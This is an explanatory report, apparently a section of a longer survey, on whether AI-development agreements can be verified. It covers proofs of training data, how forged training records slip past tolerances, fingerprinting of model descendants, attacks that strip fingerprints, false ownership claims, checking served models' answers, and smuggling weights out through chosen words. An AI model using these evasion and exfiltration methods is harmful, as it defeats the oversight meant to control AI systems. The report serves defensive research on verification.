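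Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning shortly before the member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) by Breyer, who campaigns against the law. Bart Preneel, who co-wrote both the study of portraits and the 2026 analysis of PhotoDNA, signed a similar letter in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. His results don't depend on his position, but he is both a participant in the dispute and a source of evidence for it.

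Encrypted messages may lose their exemption. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave them out, but Reuter describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, to remove their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026. If they can't agree, the July rules will remain in force until they expire.

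## Can a developer prove which data a model was trained on?

A developer can give good evidence that a model came mainly from the data it declares if it shows the verifier almost everything and the verifier can rerun parts of the training. Proving that nothing else went in is much harder. In 2026, a company trained a language model in a way that lets anyone check each step exactly, but this cost about five times as much as ordinary training, and the model was tiny compared with those of leading developers. Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't reveal whether the declared data included a reworded copy of a banned text.

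### What a hash of the dataset shows

A commitment to a dataset lets others check that the file hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the developer trained on it. The developer could have hashed a harmless collection of encyclopedia articles and trained on something else.

Hashing more of the record doesn't solve this. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) points out that an intact chain shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards, not that the claimed training produced the record or that the program writing it was accurate.

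One solution is for a third party to run the training. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the developer submits its model, data and settings to a platform, which runs the job and signs hashes of everything it used. The evidence is then only as trustworthy as the platform. Rival states would have to agree on who operated it, and leading developers would have to give up training in their own data centres. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the training process itself.

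### Rerunning part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the verifier repeat some of the training. A program trains a model in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, calculates how changing each weight would reduce the model's errors on them, and adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone who has the earlier weights, the batch and the settings can repeat the step.

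The prover saves the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. It also records the settings, which examples it used in each interval, and a hash of those examples. The verifier runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random. It then picks the intervals in which the weights changed most, repeats the training for those intervals, and accepts the record if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

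where W is the saved set of weights, W′ is the verifier's own result, d is the distance between them and δ is the tolerance.

The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round after every addition, so their order affects the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away. But 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs and between chips, and the small differences build up.

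Like the matching threshold τ, the tolerance δ trades one kind of error against another. If δ is too small, the verifier rejects honest developers whose hardware differs from its own, and if it is too large, the verifier accepts records of training that never happened. Jia and colleagues recommend calibrating δ beforehand for the particular hardware, model and dataset, and suggest that the law could set an acceptable range.

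### False records that passed

Proof-of-learning was meant for ownership disputes and outsourced training. Someone who stole a model and claimed to have trained it would need to forge a training record. Jia and colleagues argued, from analysis and experiments, that forging one would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

Other researchers soon disproved this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false records that passed the check and took much less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that these forgeries worked only with loose settings, which the verifier could tighten. But their own forgeries passed under many settings and needed far less computation than the earlier ones. Several members of this second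 team, including Jia, had helped design the original scheme.

Fang and colleagues also explain why it is hard to choose the tolerance. The verifier needs a tolerance no lower than some minimum to accept a given share of honest steps, say 99%, and no higher than some maximum to reject a given share of forged ones. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, no tolerance can do both. Image hashes have the same problem when the distances for altered copies overlap with those for unrelated pictures.

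Nobody knows how to calculate the best tolerance for training, because the noise depends on the developer's hardware and software. A tolerance that scales with the size of each update stopped every attack known in 2022, but Fang and colleagues couldn't prove that it would stop new ones. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

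### Proof-of-training-data

The cost of forgery matters less in an AI agreement, because a state that wants to hide its training data already has the model and might spend more on a false record than it spent on training. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The proof must resist any forgery that a prover could feasibly compute, even one that takes more computation than the original training.

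The training transcript has to meet two conditions. *Uniqueness* means that the prover can't find a different dataset on which honest training would have produced the same final weights. *Faithfulness* means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that didn't come from training on the declared data.

**Fixing the seed and the data order.** Uniqueness would be impossible if the prover could choose any starting point. It could simply declare that the finished model was its "random" starting point. Choi and colleagues remove this freedom by computing a random seed s from the dataset itself:

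s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator uses s to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples.

If the prover changes one letter in one document, s changes completely, and the altered dataset requires different starting weights and an unrelated order. The prover learns the order only after fixing the data, so it can't tailor documents to a particular moment in training. This avalanche effect, which makes a cryptographic hash useless for recognising altered copies, makes a false record much harder to construct.

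**Comparing the weights.** When the verifier reruns an interval, the scaled gap between its own weights and the declared ones is

error = ‖W′ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖W′ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the declared weights at the start and end of the interval, and W′ is the verifier's result. If both runs moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.5 apart, the error would be 0.05. If they ended 6 apart, it would be 0.6. Dividing by the distance moved lets the verifier use the same scale for intervals with large and small changes.

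**Testing what the model has memorised.** Rerunning is expensive, so Choi and colleagues also designed a cheaper test, based on a model's *loss* on a text, a measure of how badly it predicts the words. They define the memorisation of a document d by a model with weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

where the held-out documents are ones that the developer kept out of training. If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, M is 0.2. They found that, on average, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document and then gradually fades. The documents declared for an interval should therefore stand out at the checkpoint that follows it. If the prover made up the checkpoint, they usually won't.

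Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They also found the pattern in published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights. It was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. By testing 1% of the documents, they could detect checkpoints they had made up to fill a gap in a false record.

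The same test can put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Ten percent of held-out documents have a jump in memorisation below the 10th percentile for that group. If the developer had skipped all the declared documents, about 10% of them would also fall below that threshold. If only 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them. In the experiments, this bound was close to the true value for honest training, and it distinguished honest runs from those in which the developer skipped even small amounts of data.

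Using 1% of the documents, the new tests require as little as 1.3% of the computing used for training. That figure excludes rerunning parts of the training. The GPT-2 run had 18 intervals, so repeating one would add about 5.6%.

### What the transcript can miss

Choi and colleagues call their method an opening proposal. They don't claim to have proved it secure, and they expect others to attack it. They also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The developer can't fix the data from those attempts in advance, so the seed can't depend on it. This is a large gap because leading developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

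Undeclared additions are a more basic problem, because a verifier can't test whether a model has memorised a document the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one interval, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and rerunning the interval exposed the difference. A smaller addition in a few intervals would have escaped detection. They accept that any check that uses much less computation than full retraining will almost certainly miss a change of only a few documents. They also say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

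The verifier also has to see the training data, the weights and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the developer hands over only hashes and the full records stay on the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposes rerunning parts of the training in a mutually trusted data centre. This would protect the records much better than sending them to a rival government, but the two sides would first have to build a facility that neither could spy on or sabotage.

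### How close a forged record comes to a real one

Some researchers have also tried to forge records that make the same model appear to have come from different data. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, studied whether a developer could use such records to deny having trained on a particular example. They produced records that supported a false denial for at least 98.8% of the examples in one standard collection of small images and at least 87.8% in another. They couldn't do this for examples that didn't resemble the rest of the data.

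If those records could fool a careful verifier, no developer could prove what it had trained on. Earlier researchers hadn't compared the errors in forged records with the errors in honest reruns, so Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), using four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights.

| What the forger replaced | Number format | Forged error compared with the largest honest error |
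|---|---|---|
| Every example in a batch | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Every example in a batch | bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | At least 100 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | About the same, or 10 times as large |

These results greatly weaken the earlier concern about replacing a whole dataset, at least with the known methods and a well-chosen tolerance. They are less reassuring about single documents. Replacing one example in a batch changes the average only slightly, and even less in a larger batch. Large language models often train in bfloat16 with over a thousand passages in each batch, so one forged passage might be even harder to detect than in these experiments, though this extrapolates from very small models.

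Suliman and colleagues point out that a forger has to hide an example every time it appears in training, and that the forged error varied widely from one stage to another. In their experiments each example appeared many times, which gave the verifier many chances to notice. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run ended before completing one pass through its dataset, so a forger would have had to hide each document only once.

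The tolerance also has to suit the verifier's hardware. When Suliman and colleagues reran training on the same type of graphics card, the honest error for one model was about 10⁻⁸, but it could reach 10⁻⁶ on a different type. A verifier that set its tolerance using only its own card could therefore reject an honest developer whose error was 100 times the limit. The developer could remove the error entirely by supplying the same hardware, software and settings and using a mode that fixes the order of additions, but a verifier may not have access to the same chips.

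Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved in *The Measure of Deception* that, under certain assumptions, data points able to imitate another point's effect on the weights are extremely rare, and they concluded that forgery is fundamentally limited. But their probability bounds apply to points drawn at random, whereas a forger would search for suitable ones. Unrelated pictures also very rarely match by accident under PDQ, yet researchers could force a match for every pair they tried.

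### Checking every step exactly

The simplest way to deal with the tolerance is to remove it. In 2026 the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone could repeat any step and get the same bits, even on a different make of chip. To do this, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) fixed the order of every addition, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

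The verifier can then compare cryptographic hashes of its own result and the declared weights. If the hashes match, the step is correct, and if even one bit of the weights differs, something is wrong. Forging a near match no longer helps, so a prover can't hide an undeclared document in a step that somebody reruns, however small the document's effect on the weights.

But somebody has to rerun that step, and rerunning every step takes at least as much computing as the original training. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. This works for a public dataset but would be much harder for a secret one, because each volunteer would see part of the data.

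Exact repetition was also expensive. The run took 48 high-end AI chips about a month and cost, by the team's estimate, around five times as much as an efficient ordinary run. They kept the cost down by using 8-bit whole numbers for much of the arithmetic. On a single eight-chip machine, their exact method was about 12 times slower than ordinary training in bfloat16. The 8-bit model also learned slightly less well than an ordinary version trained on the same data.

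*OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as hard to deploy in training systems built for speed, and instead rechecks randomly chosen parts, allowing differences within a measured tolerance. The disagreement is partly about what the proof is for. A fivefold cost would be unacceptable for routine checks on customers' training jobs, but two states might accept it for a few models that worried them both.

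### Recording the training as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer's own computers produce evidence during training. At every step, a program records a hash of the data and a short numerical summary of the weights, signs the entry, and links it to the previous one. The program also reruns about 1% of the steps, chosen at random so that the developer can't predict them. An undeclared change to only a few weights should alter the summary, and a change to many weights should be easier to catch when the program reruns the step.

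They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the 2-billion-weight model, the method made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour. Choi and colleagues' statistical test was much worse at detecting added data.

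In these tests, however, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If rerunning steps were the only way to catch cheating, a developer that cheated in one step would escape detection 99% of the time, and one that cheated in 460 steps would escape about 1% of the time. A developer that needed only a few documents to plant a backdoor could put them all in one batch, though it is unclear whether the backdoor would survive the rest of training.

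The bigger concern is that the developer could tamper with the program. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. That may be reasonable for their intended use, academics competing on a public leaderboard, but it is a weak assumption for a state. Outsiders extracted NeuralHash from Apple's devices, and a government could put far more effort into attacking a program running in its own data centre.

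| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What the verifier has to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | From 1.3% of training computation, plus reruns | Statistical tests and a tolerance |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time | A program that the developer can't tamper with |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | About five times the usual cost | Enough reruns to cover the steps that matter |

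### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about the inputs. In principle, it would avoid both the disclosure and the need to trust the developer's machines. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The developer commits to a dataset in advance, then proves that each batch came from it, that the data met agreed rules, and that each change to the weights followed from the batch.

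The difficulty is the computing time such a proof requires. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is substantially harder than proving that a model produced a given output, because training takes much longer and each step depends on the previous ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural place to start, since the developer can leave most of the model unchanged and train only a small added part. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one step for a trillion-weight model would take about a day.

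Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026) are more optimistic. They point out that current rules rely on developers to report their own training, and argue that zero-knowledge proofs of training could work even for the largest models. Published tests on language models have so far used much smaller ones.

### Searching the data for banned texts

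Even if one of these methods works and the verifier knows exactly which data produced the model, the verifier still has to check whether the data contains anything the agreement bans. This check against a forbidden list is the part of the problem most similar to image hashing.

Exact copies are easy to find. Liu and Sharma record the data in a way that allows a verifier to ask whether a particular passage was in it. But their queries are exact, so changing a word is enough to hide any passage that includes it. Finding altered copies calls for a measure of similarity. A simple one breaks each text into overlapping runs of three words and calculates

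J(A, B) = (runs that appear in both texts) / (runs that appear in either text)

The sentence "The committee voted on Tuesday to delay the bridge repairs until next spring" has 11 three-word runs. If someone changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday", 8 of those runs remain, and the two versions have 14 distinct runs in total, so J is 8/14, or 0.57. In a 500-word document, changing one word in the middle would leave J at about 0.99. The verifier could treat any J above, say, 0.8 as a match, and would catch copies with scattered edits just as PhotoDNA catches compressed pictures.

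If someone rewrites the sentence as "On Tuesday, members of the committee agreed to put off fixing the bridge until the spring," the meaning is nearly the same, but the two versions have no three-word run in common, so J is 0. Any threshold low enough to catch this rewrite would also match unrelated texts.

A developer disguising banned training text would have much more freedom than someone disguising a picture, which must still look like the original. The altered text would only have to teach the model the same thing. Language models can also rewrite huge numbers of documents cheaply, so paraphrasing a whole collection would take little human work.

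The verifier could compare meanings instead, using a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. This should catch many paraphrases, but it would probably also flag lawful texts on the same subject, such as a manual on defending against the cyberattack that a banned text describes. If a search wrongly flagged one document in a million, a dataset of ten billion documents would produce 10,000 false alarms, which a team of reviewers could handle. At one in a thousand, it would produce 10 million. A developer with a copy of the network could privately reword a banned text until it no longer matched, as researchers altered pictures until NeuralHash no longer matched them.

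Any such search needs access to the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and model weights, proves that the weights came from training on that dataset, and later answers an auditor's questions about both without revealing either. The auditor could in principle ask for a similarity search. This would keep the dataset secret, but it would recognise paraphrases no better than an open search.

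A verifier who distrusts the records could also look for signs of banned texts in the model itself. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* describes a way to do this that limits the share of wrongly identified texts. The method compares the model's behaviour on suspected texts with its behaviour on texts that were definitely not in its training data. According to the paper, most earlier methods lacked this kind of error control and so couldn't provide statistically reliable evidence. But even a reliable test of this kind checks whether the model was trained on a particular text, and a model trained on a paraphrase instead would probably show weaker signs of the original.

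Synthetic data, meaning text written by another AI model, makes a list of banned documents even less useful. A model trained on banned texts could convey their information in new documents without reproducing any of the originals. The developer could declare a dataset of only these new documents and prove that it had trained on nothing else.

The verifier would then need to know where the other model came from. Jia and colleagues already require something similar. When training starts from an existing model, that model's owner must supply a record for it too. An agreement could extend this rule to any model that writes training data. But errors would accumulate with each added record. If an honest record passes the check 95% of the time, an honest developer with five records would pass all five checks only 77% of the time.

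An agreement might do better to ban an ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and test the finished model for it. The original wording of the training texts would then not matter. But Choi and colleagues warn that a developer can hide what a model is able to do, and that auditors can direct their tests better if they know what it trained on. Data records would therefore still be useful, even if they couldn't prove that a developer had obeyed the ban.

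## Can inspectors tell whether the model running is the one declared?

Inspectors can tell almost beyond doubt whether two files of model weights are identical. They can also usually recognise a model adapted from another, especially if they can look inside it. If they can recompute a model's recorded answers, they can detect a substituted or compressed model within a few hundred words. But the last two checks have to tolerate small differences, so a cheat can hide small changes within that tolerance.

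### Identical weights

A cryptographic hash of the weight file shows whether a model is an exact copy of a registered one, because nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. But any further training changes the hash completely.

Exact matching works well for a list of approved models. An honest developer can register every version it runs, including updates and compressed copies, and each will match. A cheating developer gains nothing by altering a file, because a file that matches nothing on the list counts against the developer.

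If inspectors check a file's hash against a list of banned models, any file whose hash isn't on the list passes, so changing one weight is enough to evade the check. The change needn't affect what the model does. Anyone can consistently rearrange a network's internal units without changing the results, much as 3 + 5 gives the same sum as 5 + 3. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, rearranged a model with 1.3 billion weights this way. The scores it gave to possible next words changed by less than 0.0001, which is only rounding error, but the file would have had a different hash.

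A matching hash also doesn't show whether the chips have loaded that file. To find out, an inspector needs signed hardware reports or a way to check the model's answers.

### Recognising a model's descendants

To enforce a ban, an inspector needs a model fingerprint that survives further training, compression and rearrangement. The fingerprint can come from the model's weights, the numbers it computes internally, or its answers to chosen questions.

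Comparing the weights one by one is the simplest method, but it fails if somebody rearranges them. Zhang and colleagues instead use quantities that rearrangement can't change. Their method, SELF, examines the part of a language model that determines how much attention each word pays to the others. Two matrices of weights, W_Q and W_K, work together there, and the fingerprint depends on their product:

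X = W_Q W_Kᵀ

A developer can reorder the rows with a matrix P and mix the columns with a matrix C without affecting the model's output, provided it makes the opposite change elsewhere. The product then becomes

(P W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ Pᵀ) = P X Pᵀ

C cancels out, and P only reorders the rows and columns of X. Reordering doesn't affect the singular values of X, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. SELF compares these values, and similar ones from a related product, across the first eight layers of the two models.

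In the main tests, models derived from the same original were at most 23.3 apart and unrelated models at least 34.5 apart. With a threshold of 24, SELF was right 99.6% of the time on a benchmark of 65 models. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 partly because it worked best on that benchmark, which biases the result upward. However, any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99% accuracy.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, look at how a model processes a text instead. A language model works in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers h. For each test text, they measure how much layer l changes the list relative to its size:

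ρ = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

If the list has length 10 and the layer moves it by 2, ρ is 0.2. The method, called TrFP, combines ρ with the change in ρ from one layer to the next and the total distance moved since the start. Models adapted from the same original tend to keep the same pattern. In a test on 56 models from seven families, TrFP correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones.

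At the same threshold of 0.5, three earlier methods that compare internal numbers more directly wrongly matched most of the unrelated pairs. The best, described in *AttnDiff* (2026), matched 71% of them, and the worst, REEF, matched all of them. A higher threshold would probably help AttnDiff, whose average scores were 0.99 for related pairs and 0.75 for unrelated ones, but it wouldn't fully fix REEF, which scored one model as closer to an unrelated model than to its own instruction-tuned version.

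Part of the problem was a statistical bias that made even random numbers look similar, but correcting it wasn't enough. With the bias removed, Tang and colleagues found that seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.46 with random weights and 0.69 after training. Models that learn from similar text seem to represent it in similar ways.

Image hashes had similar trouble with celebrity portraits. The same problem could affect the models an inspector most needs to tell apart, because leading developers train on much of the same public text.

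Behaviour-based fingerprints don't require access to the weights. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, construct about 300 prompts, each of which makes the original model slightly prefer one of two words as the start of its answer. A descendant should mostly have the same preferences. The inspector counts the share of prompts on which the two models agree, and treats the suspect as a descendant if this share is at least

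τ = μ + zσ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the agreement with models known to be unrelated, and z sets how strict the test is. If unrelated models agreed on 50% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a z of 3 would put the threshold at 65%.

Hu and colleagues tested their method, LLMPrint, on 693 adapted or compressed versions of five models. Using only the text of the answers, it recognised between 81% and 98% of each model's versions, depending on the model and the kind of change, and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of the others. The versions it missed had mostly lost much of their general ability, so a developer might have little use for them.

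A fingerprint that survives further training is useful for a list of banned models but risky for a list of approved ones. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with a descendant trained on another 700 billion tokens, first mostly on code and then on mathematics. TrFP gave the two models a similarity of 0.9995. If an agreement accepted any model whose fingerprint matched an approved one, a developer could train an approved model on a huge amount of forbidden data and still pass. Approved models therefore need exact hashes, even though this means registering every update.

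### Developers who know the test

Fingerprints that survive ordinary changes may still fail against someone who is trying to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten behaviour-based schemes. They assumed that the person running the model has its weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the inspector's secret questions and has no other model of the same quality. After the attacks, none of the secret questions produced the expected answer for eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% of the questions failed for the other two. The attacks generally did little harm to the model's usefulness.

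These percentages refer to questions, not models. Suppose an inspector has 16 secret questions and each still works with a probability of 6%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 63%

With 128 questions, the chance that at least one answer survives is above 99.9% if failures are independent. One surviving answer could be strong evidence if an unrelated model would almost never give it. But the failures are probably not independent, and extra questions don't help against an attack that defeats all of them.

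Nasery and colleagues didn't test fingerprints that use the weights or internal numbers, so their results are most worrying for inspectors who can only send questions to a model. The SELF, TrFP and LLMPrint papers each tested their own method against an opponent who knew how it worked.

| Method | What the inspector examines | Result against an informed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten schemes attacked by Nasery and colleagues | Answers to secret questions | 100% of questions failed for eight schemes, 94% and 65% for the others |
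| LLMPrint | Answers to secret prompts | Complete evasion if the prompts leaked, much less if only the method was known |
| TrFP | Internal numbers on secret texts | Still matched on the secret texts, but not on texts the opponent had chosen |
| SELF | Weights | Still matched after the attack had badly damaged the model |

LLMPrint and TrFP depend on keeping the test inputs secret. When an opponent trained a model to look different on the opponent's own texts, TrFP's similarity on those texts fell towards −1, the lowest possible score, but it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the inspector's texts. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports a similar result for a behaviour-based scheme. When half the secret questions leaked, further training could erase the leaked fingerprints completely, though fingerprints spread over several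 questions held up better.

An inspector should therefore assume that each set of test inputs works only once. Replacing them is easy with TrFP, which worked with five different collections of ordinary text and needed only 100 to 200 examples. It takes more computing with LLMPrint, which needed about 60 hours on one graphics card to produce 300 prompts for a model with 8 billion weights. With either method, the inspector could reveal the inputs only after the developer had handed over a hash of the weights, so that the developer couldn't adapt the model to them.

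SELF has no inputs to keep secret, so a developer could practise against it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 to move its fingerprint away from the original model's. The distance stayed below 17, within the threshold of 24, even when the model's performance had deteriorated badly. They also tried to make the fingerprint resemble that of Qwen2.5, an unrelated model from Alibaba. It remained about 53 away from Qwen2.5's and only 6 from the original's, although the attack had nearly destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

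These results are encouraging, but the people who designed the methods also designed the attacks. Proof-of-learning also seemed hard to forge until other researchers attacked it. Tang and colleagues tried their informed attack on only two models, and they say stronger attacks have yet to be studied.

Some newer behaviour-based schemes may also do better than those Nasery and colleagues attacked. *iSeal* (2025) reports perfect recognition on 12 models against more than ten attacks, including attempts to alter the answers during the check. It is therefore too early to conclude that checks from outside can't work, though independent tests would be more convincing than the designers' own.

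A developer can also copy a model without using its weights, by training a new model on its outputs. SELF can't detect this. Zhang and colleagues tested FuseLLM-7B, which started from Llama 2's weights and also learned from the outputs of two other models. SELF measured a distance of 0.4 from Llama 2 but 45 and 56 from the other two, which it classified as unrelated. To enforce a ban on copying through outputs, an inspector would have to rely on training records or tests of what the new model can do.

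### False claims of descent

A dishonest accuser can also misuse a fingerprint. Planting an image match requires altering a picture, but accusing a developer of copying a model may only require choosing the evidence. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies schemes in which the accuser supplies test inputs and the answers that a stolen model should give. The researchers prepared inputs on which independently trained models would also tend to give those answers. Their false claims succeeded against all five schemes they tested, including claims against the model behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

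The accuser had to commit to the evidence before the accused model existed. This requirement stopped some simpler forgeries but not these, because a time-stamped commitment shows when the accuser prepared the evidence, not whether the evidence is specific to the accuser's model.

The usual threshold trade-off applies here too. A judge who requires more agreement makes false claims harder but lets more altered copies escape detection. Liu and colleagues think the most sensible threshold lies between the scores of independent models and those of known copies, and their attack also succeeded against that threshold.

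Their experiments used image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues later found the same weakness in fingerprints for language models. Under a method called HuRef, they raised the measured similarity between Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5 from 28% to 95% by choosing the inputs, without changing either model. With another method, REEF, an accuser could pick a favourable collection of texts. Seven models unrelated to Llama 2 scored 0.19 to 0.24 for similarity to it on one standard collection and 0.59 to 0.68 on another.

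*FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a fingerprint designed to resist false claims, though Zhang and colleagues think it makes them harder, not impossible. SELF uses no inputs, so it avoids the problem of chosen inputs. An accuser could still try to give its own model the fingerprint of someone else's, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues attempted with Qwen2.5.

Under an AI agreement, a state might falsely claim that a rival's model descended from a banned or stolen one to trigger an intrusive inspection. The accuser therefore shouldn't choose the test inputs, but the developer shouldn't know them in advance either. The two sides could draw them at random together after the developer has committed to its weights. No experiment has tested this arrangement, but it would prevent the accuser from choosing the inputs, which the published false claims relied on.

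### Checking a model's answers

Even if inspectors have examined the right model, the developer might run a different one. Inspectors can check this by recomputing some of the recorded answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing so.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. Many systems then add random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a temperature T that controls how varied the text is, and choose the token with the highest total:

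zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a random-number generator that starts from a known number, the seed. An inspector who has the model, the prompt, the answer and the seed can recalculate the totals and check whether the same token has the highest total. Checking takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the inspector already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

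One different token doesn't prove that something is wrong, because rounding can make honest runs of the same model produce different scores. This also happens when a verifier reruns training, but here the differences also depend on how many requests the server is handling together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no random noise, produced 80 different answers.

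These rounding differences matter when two tokens have nearly equal totals. Suppose the provider's chip gives "river" 5.301 and "stream" 5.300, while the inspector's chip gives them 5.300 and 5.301. The provider writes "river", but the inspector's calculation favours "stream". Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far the written token t fell short of the inspector's preferred one:

δ = (highest z) − z_t

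Rounding can easily explain the δ of 0.001 in this example, but a δ of 2 would be much harder to explain. The inspector caps extreme values of δ, averages the results over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs. The provider and the inspector agreed on more than 98% of tokens. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight.

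The threshold has to be wider when the agreement permits more kinds of hardware. Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, on two types of Nvidia chip. Normal differences between the chips made it harder to detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. If an agreement allowed every common chip, inspectors might therefore be unable to detect some small changes.

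If the provider and the inspector use the same hardware and software, special code can eliminate the rounding differences. The inspector can then require an exact match, as with a cryptographic hash. Karvonen and colleagues expect most real services to be too varied for this.

Karvonen and colleagues also reduce a model's internal numbers to short fingerprints, which detect 4-bit compression of the model from only two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could write the answer some other way, run the text through the declared model and hand over the resulting fingerprints.

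An inspector without the seed can only check whether the answers look statistically like the declared model's. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that a weaker model can sometimes pass such an audit. Zero-knowledge proofs would not need the tolerance or require the inspector to see the weights, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 18 days of proving, plus 23 days of preparation, for one 2,000-token answer.

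Recomputation works best against a developer who routinely uses the wrong model. If a developer substituted another model in only one answer out of 10,000, an inspector who checked 1,000 answers at random would have about a 10% chance of checking a substituted one. The inspector also needs a complete record, because recomputing the declared model's answers can't reveal a second model whose answers the developer never recorded.

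### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An agreement that restricts a dangerous model would also have to stop others from stealing it. Someone who has taken control of a server could smuggle the weights out in the model's answers, because a choice between two plausible words can encode a bit of data. Recomputing the answers with the same random seed limits this, since many of the altered words won't match.

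Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimated how much a thief could still hide. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced it to less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and its server sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use all of that traffic would need one day. With recomputation, the theft would take at least

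1,000 / (1,000 × 0.005) = 200 days

That may be long enough for the owner to discover the intrusion or for the model to become outdated. The estimate assumes that the thief doesn't also control the computer that does the checking. The protection's false-positive rate is also unclear, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another.

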